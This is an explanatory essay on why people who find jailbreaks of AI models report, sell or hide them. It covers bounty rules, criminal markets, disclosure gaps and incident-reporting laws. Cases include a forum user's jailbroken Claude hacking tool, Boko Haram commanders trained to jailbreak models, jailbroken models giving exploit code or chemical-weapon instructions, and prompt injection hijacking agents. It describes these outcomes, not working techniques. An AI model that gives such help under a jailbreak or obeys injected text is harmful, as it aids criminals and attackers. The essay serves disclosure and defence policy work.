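# Incentives to report successful attacks on AI systems, and the reliability of independent red-team evidence

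## Successful attacks on AI systems and the people who find them

Companies that build large AI models try to stop them from helping with certain tasks, such as writing malicious software or making a biological weapon. People keep finding ways around these protections, and outsiders learn how well the protections work mostly from the attacks that someone has chosen to reveal. A researcher who finds an attack has no use for the forbidden help and may earn money or credit by reporting it to the developer. A criminal who finds the same attack has no reason to report it, because the developer would then fix the flaw and the criminal could no longer use or sell the attack.

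Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes research by Cato Networks, a security company, on a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. On 31 March 2026 he posted a tutorial on getting past the safety filters of Claude Opus, a model made by the American developer Anthropic. By 21 June he was offering a commercial hacking tool built on the same techniques, free to the first fifty people who tried it. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI security, instead reported the weaknesses it found in two models to their developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. Moonshot has since opened an internal investigation.

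### What counts as a successful attack

An attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system do what its developer has tried to prevent, and it succeeds if the system does it. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Attackers can also have other aims. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an intruder control a user's session or impersonate the user under certain conditions. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

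Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to try to prevent misuse. Anthropic's listed safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026, include safety training, access controls, monitoring after the event, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. A user who gets the model to answer one of those harmless requests has carried out a successful attack without putting anyone in more danger.

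According to Anthropic, this happened within days of the launch. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic took it offline for all users until 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the technique got past the safeguards but classes it as minor, because every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that result. Even if Anthropic is right, the attack succeeded under the definition above, and how much harm it made possible is a separate question.

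A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. Anthropic calls this the most worrying kind because a single discovery opens up a whole class of behaviour. The threshold for "universal" varies. In the Anthropic bounty that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, entrants looked for a technique that would draw detailed answers to all eight target questions, which came from various fields of harm. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of models from several developers, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse. A technique that worked only in biology could therefore count as universal on the leaderboard but fail in the bounty.

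Testers found many universal jailbreaks, as the leaderboard defines them, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Results can also improve in one field and worsen in another between a developer's models. Testers using expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four fields.

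Researchers do not agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) compares the common methods of judging success and finds them highly inconsistent. Some studies search the model's answer for keywords, which is too crude to show whether the model helped; others score the answer's toxicity or harmfulness. The same answer can count as a success on one measure but not on another, so success rates from two papers may not be comparable even when both tested the same model.

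### Two kinds of test

Red-teaming, a term that comes from military exercises, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming a model's safeguards tests whether a determined person can get past them and how much work that takes. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. News reports often confuse the two, which can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is.

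In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, evaluated the cyber-attack capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyber-attacks. The model failed at another simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed at the time. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI cautioned that such results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model. The simulations also lacked some of the defences of a real network, such as staff who respond to an intrusion.

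In a separate test of the safeguards, AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them to try. They needed six hours to develop it, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

The capability evaluation shows roughly how much damage someone could do after getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards. The jailbreak shows that, before OpenAI's updates, a skilled team could get past them in less than a working day. Neither result can replace the other, because weak safeguards against planning a cyber-attack matter little if a model can't plan one, and matter more the more capable it is.

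Evaluators who want to measure a model's ability have to prevent refusals, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. In one routine cyber evaluation, AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber-misuse classifiers switched off. Ordinary customers don't have that version, and its score would not measure how well the classifiers work. Safeguard tests, in turn, don't reliably measure ability, because red-teamers usually count an attack as successful when the model complies, even if its answer is wrong or a novice could not follow it. AISI includes this warning with its own jailbreak results.

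Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test by giving it suitable tools, good instructions and enough time. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing power an AI agent may use in a test changes both its measured capability and how fast the field appears to be advancing. A low score may therefore be the result of allowing the agent too little computing power.

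Developers and outside bodies also test how a model responds to direct, undisguised requests for harmful help, and the results are often mistaken for evidence about attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a non-profit consortium that runs standard tests of AI systems, warns against treating these scores as a measure of resistance to attack, because two systems can do equally well on direct requests yet differ greatly in how easily an attacker can bypass their safeguards.

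Even a score on real jailbreaks covers only the attacks that were tested. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how Astra would fare against an attack that OpenAI has not thought to include.

### Who looks for attacks

Malicious users want the help that safeguards withhold. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that criminals have already bypassed the protections of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. Hobbyists attack the same systems without seeking that help. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on 28 long interviews with people from a wide range of jobs who attacked the first wave of public chatbots, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. They shared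 most of their jailbreaks on public social media, and some on personal blogs or in academic papers.

Academic researchers routinely publish their findings and wrote much of the early literature on jailbreaks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites about twenty papers in which outside researchers exposed weaknesses in released models. Bounty hunters work for prizes. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws that meet its rules, and both OpenAI and Anthropic run them for attacks on safeguards. Anyone who meets the entry terms can take part, so the categories overlap. When Anthropic counted the queries in its bounty, it left out participants whose requests the classifiers had hardly ever refused, because it suspected they were using the access for something other than red-teaming.

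The remaining finders are organisations. Testing firms sell red-teaming to developers, and some also test systems on their own initiative. Non-profit evaluators include FAR.AI, a research organisation whose head, Adam Gleave, has written on the failings of jailbreak reporting. Governments also test systems, through AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States. AISI has evaluated more than thirty advanced models since November 2023. According to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI works with developers to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help the companies strengthen their systems.

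The ties these people and organizations have to the developer matter more than their professions for judging what they publish. Some testers are the developer's own staff, who have the fullest access and the largest budgets. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, in addition to the work of human experts. Staff testers also answer to the company whose product they are testing, and the company decides which of their findings to release.

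Other testers come from outside the developer but work under an agreement with it. They include contracted firms and experts whom the developer invites to try a model before release. These testers can often see more than the public can, on terms that the developer helps set. Government institutes are harder to classify. AISI is a public body, not a developer's contractor, but its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary on both sides. When it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, it had non-public access, including to versions of the models trained to answer without refusing. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a continuing collaboration that doesn't end with any single launch. AISI could not have tested in the same depth if OpenAI had declined.

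Testers with no tie to the developer use the same product as everyone else. This group includes most hobbyists and academics, and all criminals. Nobody can use a contract to stop them from publishing. However, they may be breaking the terms of service simply by testing, and they cannot tell whether the model, a classifier or the app around it stopped a request.

More than one of these groups may examine the same model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards before it went on sale, and none found a universal jailbreak. The report that led to the model's suspension came from Amazon three days after release. Amazon is one of Anthropic's commercial partners, so it is not a complete outsider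 either.

### How an attack becomes public

Regulators, customers and other researchers mostly know about attacks from a published record of academic papers, developers' safety documents, institute reports and press coverage. An existing attack enters that record only if someone finds it, the finder reports it, the recipient accepts it, and someone publishes it.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and Anthropic thinks it likely that someone will eventually find them in its models. Finding one is becoming harder, at least in some areas. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and needed about forty times as much expert effort to get past the later one's safeguards against biological misuse. As the effort required grows, casual finders drop out, leaving those who are skilled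 or well funded, both law-abiding and criminal.

Many people who find a successful attack don't report it. Criminals have an obvious reason to stay silent, but well-meaning finders hold back too. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued, and that some shared findings only with close contacts. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and that many jailbreaks go straight onto social media. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no reporting channel at 36% of the 264 AI companies it examined. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it.

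The recipient of a report has to agree that it describes a real and significant attack, and recipients disagree about this. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it so far had been either entirely benign or a minor finding. The US government had just treated one such finding as grounds for export controls. The industry had no agreed severity scale, so neither could point to a common standard. When a finder posts an attack publicly, readers make the same judgement. Trim's techniques entered the record because researchers at Cato Networks read his forum posts and took them seriously.

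A finding may still stay private after it is accepted. For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with the companies concerned. In December 2025 it published a selection in aggregate form, and it left both names out of its comparison of the two systems six months apart.

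## Why malicious users hide working attacks and testers sometimes report them

Someone who finds a working attack on an AI model can use it, sell it, publish it, report it to the developer or stay silent. Using it gets them help the developer tried to withhold, and selling it brings money from others who want that help. Publishing it can build their reputation, and reporting it may earn a bounty. Staying silent brings no reward, but it requires no effort or expense and leaves the other options open.

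A finder who weighs only personal gain will report the attack if

p × B + C − L − T − S > A

Here p is the chance that the developer accepts the report and pays for it, and B is the bounty. C is credit, meaning the reputation, job offers and invitations that follow from a known discovery. L is the expected loss from a lawsuit or a closed account, T is the value of the time reporting takes, and S is the loss from secrecy. A is what the finder would get from the best of the other four options.

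### What goes into the decision

The finder has to guess p. Someone else may have reported the same attack first, and developers grade severity themselves, often by rules they don't publish, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. The finder also has to guess L, which covers only the added risk of identifying themselves and admitting the attack to the developer, since testing alone may already break the terms of service. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules, reduces L.

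T covers only the work that remains after finding an attack, such as reproducing it, writing it up and answering the developer's questions. It excludes the weeks spent finding the attack, because those have already been spent whether or not the researcher reports it. Those weeks matter to the earlier decision of whether to look for attacks at all, which a researcher makes without knowing if there is anything to find.

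S arises when the developer requires a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the finder from revealing the attack without the developer's consent. A researcher who signs can't present the work at a conference or show it to an employer. She may be unable to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

Suppose a researcher has no legal worries and would otherwise stay silent, so L and A are both zero. All the figures here are invented. She has a 20% chance of a $25,000 bounty, which is worth $5,000 on average. Reporting would take $2,000 worth of her time, and she puts the cost of secrecy at $4,000. Reporting therefore has a net value of −$1,000 to her, and she does not report. If the developer drops the secrecy requirement and she gains credit worth $1,000 by publishing after the repair, the net value rises to $4,000 and she reports.

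The developer could also have persuaded her to report without giving up secrecy, but only by paying more or paying more often. Under the original terms, she breaks even at a bounty of $30,000 or at a 24% chance of payment. Changing the contract costs the developer no money but leaves it with less control over what the public learns.

Secrecy is easy to count twice in this calculation. If the researcher's best alternative is to publish at once, and publishing is worth $4,000 to her, that amount belongs in A and S should be zero. Reporting is worth $3,000 to her, so she is still $1,000 worse off if she reports.

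Reporting also carries considerable risk that the average payoff doesn't show. Even on the better terms, four out of five reporters receive no bounty and end up $1,000 behind, because their credit is worth less than their time. A salaried researcher can absorb that loss, but a freelancer with rent to pay may decline to report even when the average payoff is positive.

### When the finder can sell or use the attack

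Someone willing to sell the same attack might expect to make $10,000 (also an invented figure), after allowing for the risk of arrest and of buyers who don't pay. Reporting it under the better terms is worth only $4,000 to him, so he sells. To match the sale, the developer would have to raise the bounty to $55,000 or pay for 44% of such reports.

Someone who uses the attack is even harder to persuade to report it. Reporting it would lead the developer to fix the flaw, so the user would give up all future income from the attack for a chance at one payment. The bounty therefore has to exceed the value of everything the user still hopes to do with the attack, and the user knows that value better than the developer does.

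An attack can keep some of its value after one company fixes the flaw. If it works on several companies' models, reporting it to one leaves the others vulnerable. Publishing an attack doesn't reliably get it fixed either. Trim's forum tutorial had been public for nearly three months when he began selling his hacking tool. If the techniques in it still worked then, they still had value, and the tutorial had served as advertising.

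The threat of losing an account deters criminals much less than it deters honest testers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trim said he had bought access to Claude from a reseller on Telegram for $4. If Anthropic closes that account, he can buy another. A researcher who works under her own name may lose a tool she needs every day and the records of her tests. A developer that bans people for testing will therefore mostly discourage those who would have reported what they found.

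A person can sometimes take more than one of the five options. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had broken into. Those payments were apparently for flaws in ordinary software, and the evidence for them is his own boast. Still, the case fits the condition, because once a criminal has taken what he wants from a flaw, or expects someone else to report it soon, his best alternative is worth almost nothing and even a small bounty is attractive. A developer that receives a report therefore can't assume that the attack hasn't already been used.

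### The market for jailbreaks

Companies that monitor criminal forums have found people buying and selling jailbreaks. Group-IB, a security company, counted 251 posts on dark-web forums that requested jailbreaks or offered them for sale in the first nine months of 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. This suggests growing interest, but the count combines buyers with sellers and doesn't show how many sales took place. Group-IB also sells protection against such threats.

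Group-IB found a vendor on a Russian-language forum renting out reusable jailbreak templates for several well-known models by subscription. Subscriptions suit templates that developers keep patching against, because the buyer pays for replacements as well as the current version. They also make patches less of a threat to the seller, as long as he can find new methods quickly enough.

Other sellers charge for access to a jailbroken model without revealing the jailbreak. Google has described underground services that claim to run their own AI models but pass customers' requests to jailbroken commercial ones. This lets a seller charge many customers for one attack while hiding the method from rivals and from researchers who pose as buyers. Such a seller has even less reason to report the attack to the developer for a single payment.

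Rapid7, also a security company, lists stolen AI accounts and open-weight models among the other goods on this market. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a buyer can remove its safeguards and the developer can't restore them. These models probably hold down the price of jailbreaks for tasks that a weaker model can do. A jailbreak of the strongest commercial models should sell for a high price only to buyers who need abilities they can't get elsewhere.

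Some posts on these forums are boasts. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking user who claimed on 10 June 2026, one day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, to have got around the model's restrictions. Nobody is known to have confirmed the claim. Forum users have reason to exaggerate because a reputation for skill helps them sell things later. The number of posts is therefore a poor guide to the number of working attacks.

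Selling a flaw in ordinary software can pay far more than reporting it to the vendor. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker that buys flaws for resale to governments, advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into iPhones. Apple doubled its top bounty in 2025, to $2 million before bonuses. These are advertised maximums for very rare finds, and most flaws earn far less from either buyer.

Prices for software flaws are a weak guide to the price of a jailbreak. A government that buys an iPhone flaw can get into a particular person's phone, which it may have no other way of doing. A jailbreak gives the buyer help with a task, and another model or a human expert may be able to give similar help. The developer can also change the model on its own servers at any time, without waiting for users to install an update. These differences should make most jailbreaks cheaper than the best software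 flaws, but the forum counts include no completed sales to check this against.

### Why people report anyway

Most researchers would never sell an attack to criminals at any price, so a modest bounty can persuade them to report even when the black market pays more, and some report for free. For them, A is the value of publishing or staying silent, and a developer competes only with those options. Raising bounties to match criminal prices would be an expensive way to influence people who were not going to sell.

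Higher pay has a limited effect even on bounty hunters. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed data from the bounty platform HackerOne and estimated that a 10% rise in bounties brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They concluded that much of the hunters' motivation is not financial.

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), however, Akgul and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people who look for software flaws, and found that they most valued payment and the chance to learn. Reputation ranked near the bottom. Both findings can be true. Hunters may want to be paid but still not do much more work when the payment rises by a tenth, because skill and spare time limit what they can find. Both studies concern ordinary software, though, and neither could include people who avoid bounty programmes altogether.

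The hunters in the 2023 study complained most about poor communication, such as slow replies and disputes over reports. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) also stresses explaining delays and decisions promptly, and recognising good work. Parsons is an executive at Intigriti, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs bounty programmes for other companies, but he accepts that nobody has yet established the right incentives for people who test AI safeguards.

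Jailbreakers who post their work on social media are the clearest example of people a bounty doesn't attract. The hobbyists in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* posted theirs when there was hardly anyone to pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers still choose to publish on the social network X rather than sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). An NDA takes away the main reward for someone who wants an audience, and losing it can matter more to them than any likely bounty. One commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote of OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 that the work was of great interest, but that an NDA was "a lot to ask".

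People also publish attacks to put pressure on a company. They may be angry at how it treated an earlier report, or may think it will repair the flaw only once everyone can see it. The condition for reporting has no term for motives such as spite or conscience, and can include them only by assigning them arbitrary values.

Barton-Cooper seems to have acted out of conscience when he reported a universal jailbreak in a model from xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in October 2025. The company's bounty programme excluded problems of that kind, but he emailed the company evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Under the condition, he would have been expected to stay silent, since there was no bounty and little prospect of credit. The condition is a better guide to what happens next, because a researcher who gets no answer has less reason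 to spend time on a second report.

The condition is most useful for comparing the terms a developer might offer to people who are already inclined to report. It is much less useful for predicting how many people will report, because many finders care most about things that have no market price.

### How hidden attacks come to light

Malicious users don't report their attacks, so others learn of them only when someone else discovers them. Developers are well placed to do this because they can see what people type into their models. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware sellers.

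Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable and novel rather than typical, so they don't show how common misuse is. The report also includes only cases that Anthropic detected and chose to publish. In one case, a criminal ran his attacks for about three weeks on an access key stolen from one of his targets. Such activity reaches the developer under a legitimate customer's name.

Only one of the cases involved Claude Fable or Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and that was illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Strong safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period, so criminals had little time to misuse it. Any misuse that went unnoticed would also be missing from the report.

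Threat reports record misuse, which does not always require an attack. A criminal may get a model's help without bypassing any safeguards because his request looks like ordinary programming. Victims are no better off in such cases, but a reader who counts every case in a threat report as a jailbreak will overstate how often safeguards fail under attack.

Some criminals give themselves away through carelessness. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of accounts for trying to develop malware, and linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because their users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. Criminals who want only money can stay hidden for longer than those who want credit from other criminals, because getting credit means showing their work, and investigators read the same channels.

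Police usually get involved after the harm has happened. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas announced that the man who had blown up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and had warned him against illegal activity. The police had therefore found a dangerous use of the model, but not clearly a successful attack on its safeguards.

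### Two reported cases

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite misuse by Russian cybercriminals and by Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, as reasons to address jailbreaks urgently. The evidence for the Russian case is good, if "Russian" means Russian-speaking. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* is a first-hand account of a man who posed as an American patriot while running a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. He used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini to write posts, manage his servers and guess passwords. The security company found him because he had accidentally left his working files exposed.

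Trend Micro counted 29 cracked website administrator accounts, at least one company break-in and at least one emptied cryptocurrency wallet. His profits appear to have been small. Trend Micro found no sign that he was working for Russia and considers fraud the likelier motive. In a follow-up, it analysed 200 logs of his sessions with Gemini from March and April 2026. The logs are unusually direct evidence because they record what he asked for and what the model did. This evidence exists only because of his mistake.

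It is less clear how long he went unnoticed. He began using AI in September 2025. Trend Micro dates its discovery to May 2026, but also states in the same article that subscribers to its intelligence service first received the research in February.

The evidence about Boko Haram comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. She writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that she spoke to them in summer 2025 and early 2026, and that the group had used AI in its operations since 2023. HSToday's detailed account of her study, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, reports that former members described foreign trainers who taught selected commanders to jailbreak models. When a company blocked an account, they moved to another.

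The claim that Boko Haram trained people in jailbreaking rests on the testimony of several former members. This is much stronger evidence than rumour, but it doesn't include a record of what the models answered. About ten of the 27 spoke of using AI in connection with explosives, according to enikos.gr's *«Ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek report that relays Al Jazeera. Most of the testimony concerns 2023 and 2024. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the same methods would defeat newer safeguards.

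Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that some former members were unequivocally willing to use chemical or biological weapons. HSToday puts it more mildly, reporting that some "expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons" while the group's actual use of AI remained conventional. Such willingness is alarming, but it isn't evidence that a jailbroken model has brought the group any closer to such a weapon.

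Developers might be able to confirm or correct the testimony from their own records. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered questions for the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but in the quoted statements they describe their general precautions and don't say whether they had detected the group's accounts. Even a careful search of the logs might miss much of the group's use, because some questions look harmless on their own. Juelich gives the example of fighters who used AI to learn how to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles.

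### Legal duties to report incidents

Governments have begun to require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models, defined by the computing power used to train them. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

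The definition of such an incident leaves out most successful attacks. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single event. It also covers some cases in which someone steals or tampers with a model's files, or a model escapes control or deceives its developer. A universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm does not qualify. Boko Haram's conventional bombs would not qualify either, because under the law a model's advice poses a catastrophic risk only if it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

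New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have covered a critical failure of a developer's technical controls if the failure was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and a powerful jailbreak might have met that test. The amended Act largely follows California's narrower definition, so New York will receive reports of much the same events as California, but sooner.

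Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it happened, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include grave harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of fundamental rights, so the EU's threshold for harm is far lower than California's.

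However, a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, and an attack in Nigeria happens outside the member states. Article 55 partly fills this gap by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But this duty also applies only once there has been an incident, so discovering an attack is not enough to trigger it.

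All these duties fall on the companies, not on the people who find attacks, and a company can report only what it knows about. The public may not see what companies report. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where officials with security clearances and AI company representatives could combine what they know about terrorists' use of AI. She told the Washington Examiner that companies may see suspicious behaviour, intelligence agencies may hold secret reports, and researchers may learn things from interviews, but that there is no safe way to put this information together. Such a centre could examine misuse long before it killed 50 people. But it would work with classified intelligence and companies' private data, so most of what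 it learned would stay inside the centre.

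## How prize rules decide which attacks testers look for and submit

A bounty's rules determine which attacks are worth looking for. Once someone has found an attack, the rules also set the payment (B in the reporting condition) and largely determine the chance of receiving it (p). If an attack doesn't qualify, p is zero, however dangerous the attack is.

OpenAI ran two programmes with very different rules in 2026. On 25 March it opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public, mainly for flaws in its AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). In April it began admitting selected researchers to a private bounty on GPT-5.5's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all five of the company's test questions.

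### Which attacks qualify

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways of evading account restrictions such as bans. It excludes all jailbreaks, including serious ones, although OpenAI's examples are trivial, such as getting a model to use rude language. People who find serious jailbreaks have to apply to a private campaign on a particular kind of harm, when OpenAI runs one.

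Some serious attacks qualify for neither programme. A freelancer who had found AISI's universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 could not have claimed under the Safety Bug Bounty, because it was a jailbreak, or under the biology bounty, because it concerned cyber. She could only have asked for an exception, which OpenAI considers case by case when a flaw offers a direct path to user harm and the company can take "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

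The second condition favours flaws that OpenAI can repair easily. An attack that exploits a general weakness of the model, with no obvious fix, is less likely to earn anything, although criminals could use it for longer. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks counts the lack of a quick fix towards a higher grade. Anthropic has also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but its announcement did not mention payment.

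Ordinary software flaws can pay better than jailbreaks. OpenAI's bug bounty offers up to $172,000, with bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times what the company now offers for a universal biology jailbreak. Few reports will earn the maximum, but testers who can find both have a financial reason to look for software flaws instead.

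### Attacks that work only some of the time

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker hijacks someone else's agent. OpenAI accepts such reports only if the attack works at least half the time, a threshold it does not set for the programme's other categories.

Requiring a minimum success rate for prizes spares the company's staff from investigating attacks that worked only by chance, since a model may behave differently each time it gets the same input. It also gives testers a reason to make their attacks more reliable. But an unreliable attack can still do a lot of damage. One that works 20% of the time and reaches 1,000 agents will hijack about 200 of them. A tester who can't get an attack above the minimum has no financial reason to report it.

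Testers also can't be sure whether an attack meets the 50% threshold. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of working at least five times, while one with a true rate of exactly 50% has about a 38% chance of working fewer than five times. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of trials. Specifying it would remove some of the uncertainty, and paying in proportion to the success rate would still reward testers for reporting less reliable attacks.

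### Paying only the first finder

If four equally fast researchers each find a universal jailbreak that meets the terms of the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, each has a one-in-four chance of being first and an expected payout of $6,250. Three of them receive nothing. OpenAI may make smaller awards for "partial wins", but it is unclear whether a complete jailbreak submitted second would qualify.

An expected $6,250 may still be enough to get all four attacks submitted. Participants sign an NDA when they join, so they can't publish an attack even if they don't submit it. The only drawback of submitting is the time it takes to write the report. But if participants learn that someone has already won, even an hour of writing may not seem worthwhile.

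The rule matters more when researchers decide whether to start looking. If 20 entrants, again equally fast, each have a 10% chance of finding a qualifying attack, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. OpenAI then expects to pay about $22,000, and the average entrant expects about $1,100. If each entrant spends 30 hours searching, that is $37 an hour, and at least 19 of the 20 will get nothing.

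OpenAI could spend the same amount by paying about $11,000 to every successful finder, since it would expect two. The average entrant would still expect $1,100, but the second finder would have as much reason to submit as the first. But OpenAI might pay twice for the same attack, and friends could share one jailbreak and each claim a reward.

Anthropic pays for each different attack, so a tester with a different method can be paid even if someone else has already won. Testers who find the same method still have to race each other. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 per novel universal jailbreak, compared with up to $25,000 in the company's May 2025 bounty and up to $15,000 in an earlier round.

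A prize that goes only to the first successful submission also rewards people for submitting as soon as an attack passes the test. It gives them no reason to spend more time finding out why the attack works or whether it works on other subjects, even though the developer would need to know both to fix the flaw properly.

On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the biology bounty into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. OpenAI no longer uses the word "first" in the announcement, but it doesn't promise to pay every finder either. Four successful researchers would receive $50,000 each if every finder is paid, but could expect only $12,500 each if the reward goes to the first and they have equal chances of being first. Researchers deciding whether to spend weeks on the search would want to know which rule applies.

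The prize increase applied to GPT-5.5 as well as the newer GPT-5.6, so a researcher who had held back a GPT-5.5 jailbreak in June could hope to earn twice as much for it in July. People who expect another increase have a reason to wait, though a rule that pays only the first successful submission makes waiting risky because someone else may submit first.

Anthropic relaxed its own first-only rule in February 2025, after inviting the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its classifiers. It had offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants got past all eight, including two who would have received nothing under the announced rules. Anthropic paid those two in recognition of their effort, bringing the total to $55,000. Such discretionary payments may encourage people to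 enter the next contest, but entrants can't count on them when deciding whether to take part.

### A fixed list of questions

A fixed list of questions lets a developer score every entry in the same way and compare one round with the next. Participants also know exactly what to aim at. One of the four successful participants in Anthropic's challenge had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question and adapt the technique for some of the others. Anthropic called that jailbreak borderline universal and decided that two more of the four had answered all eight questions without a universal jailbreak.

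Prize rules also set how many questions an attack must answer. OpenAI used ten in the biology bounty it announced in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and in its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), but only five for GPT-5.5. If an attack has an independent 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, it will get answers to all five in about 33% of attempts and to all ten in about 11%. A shorter list should therefore bring in more successful entries, but each success is weaker evidence that the attack works on everything.

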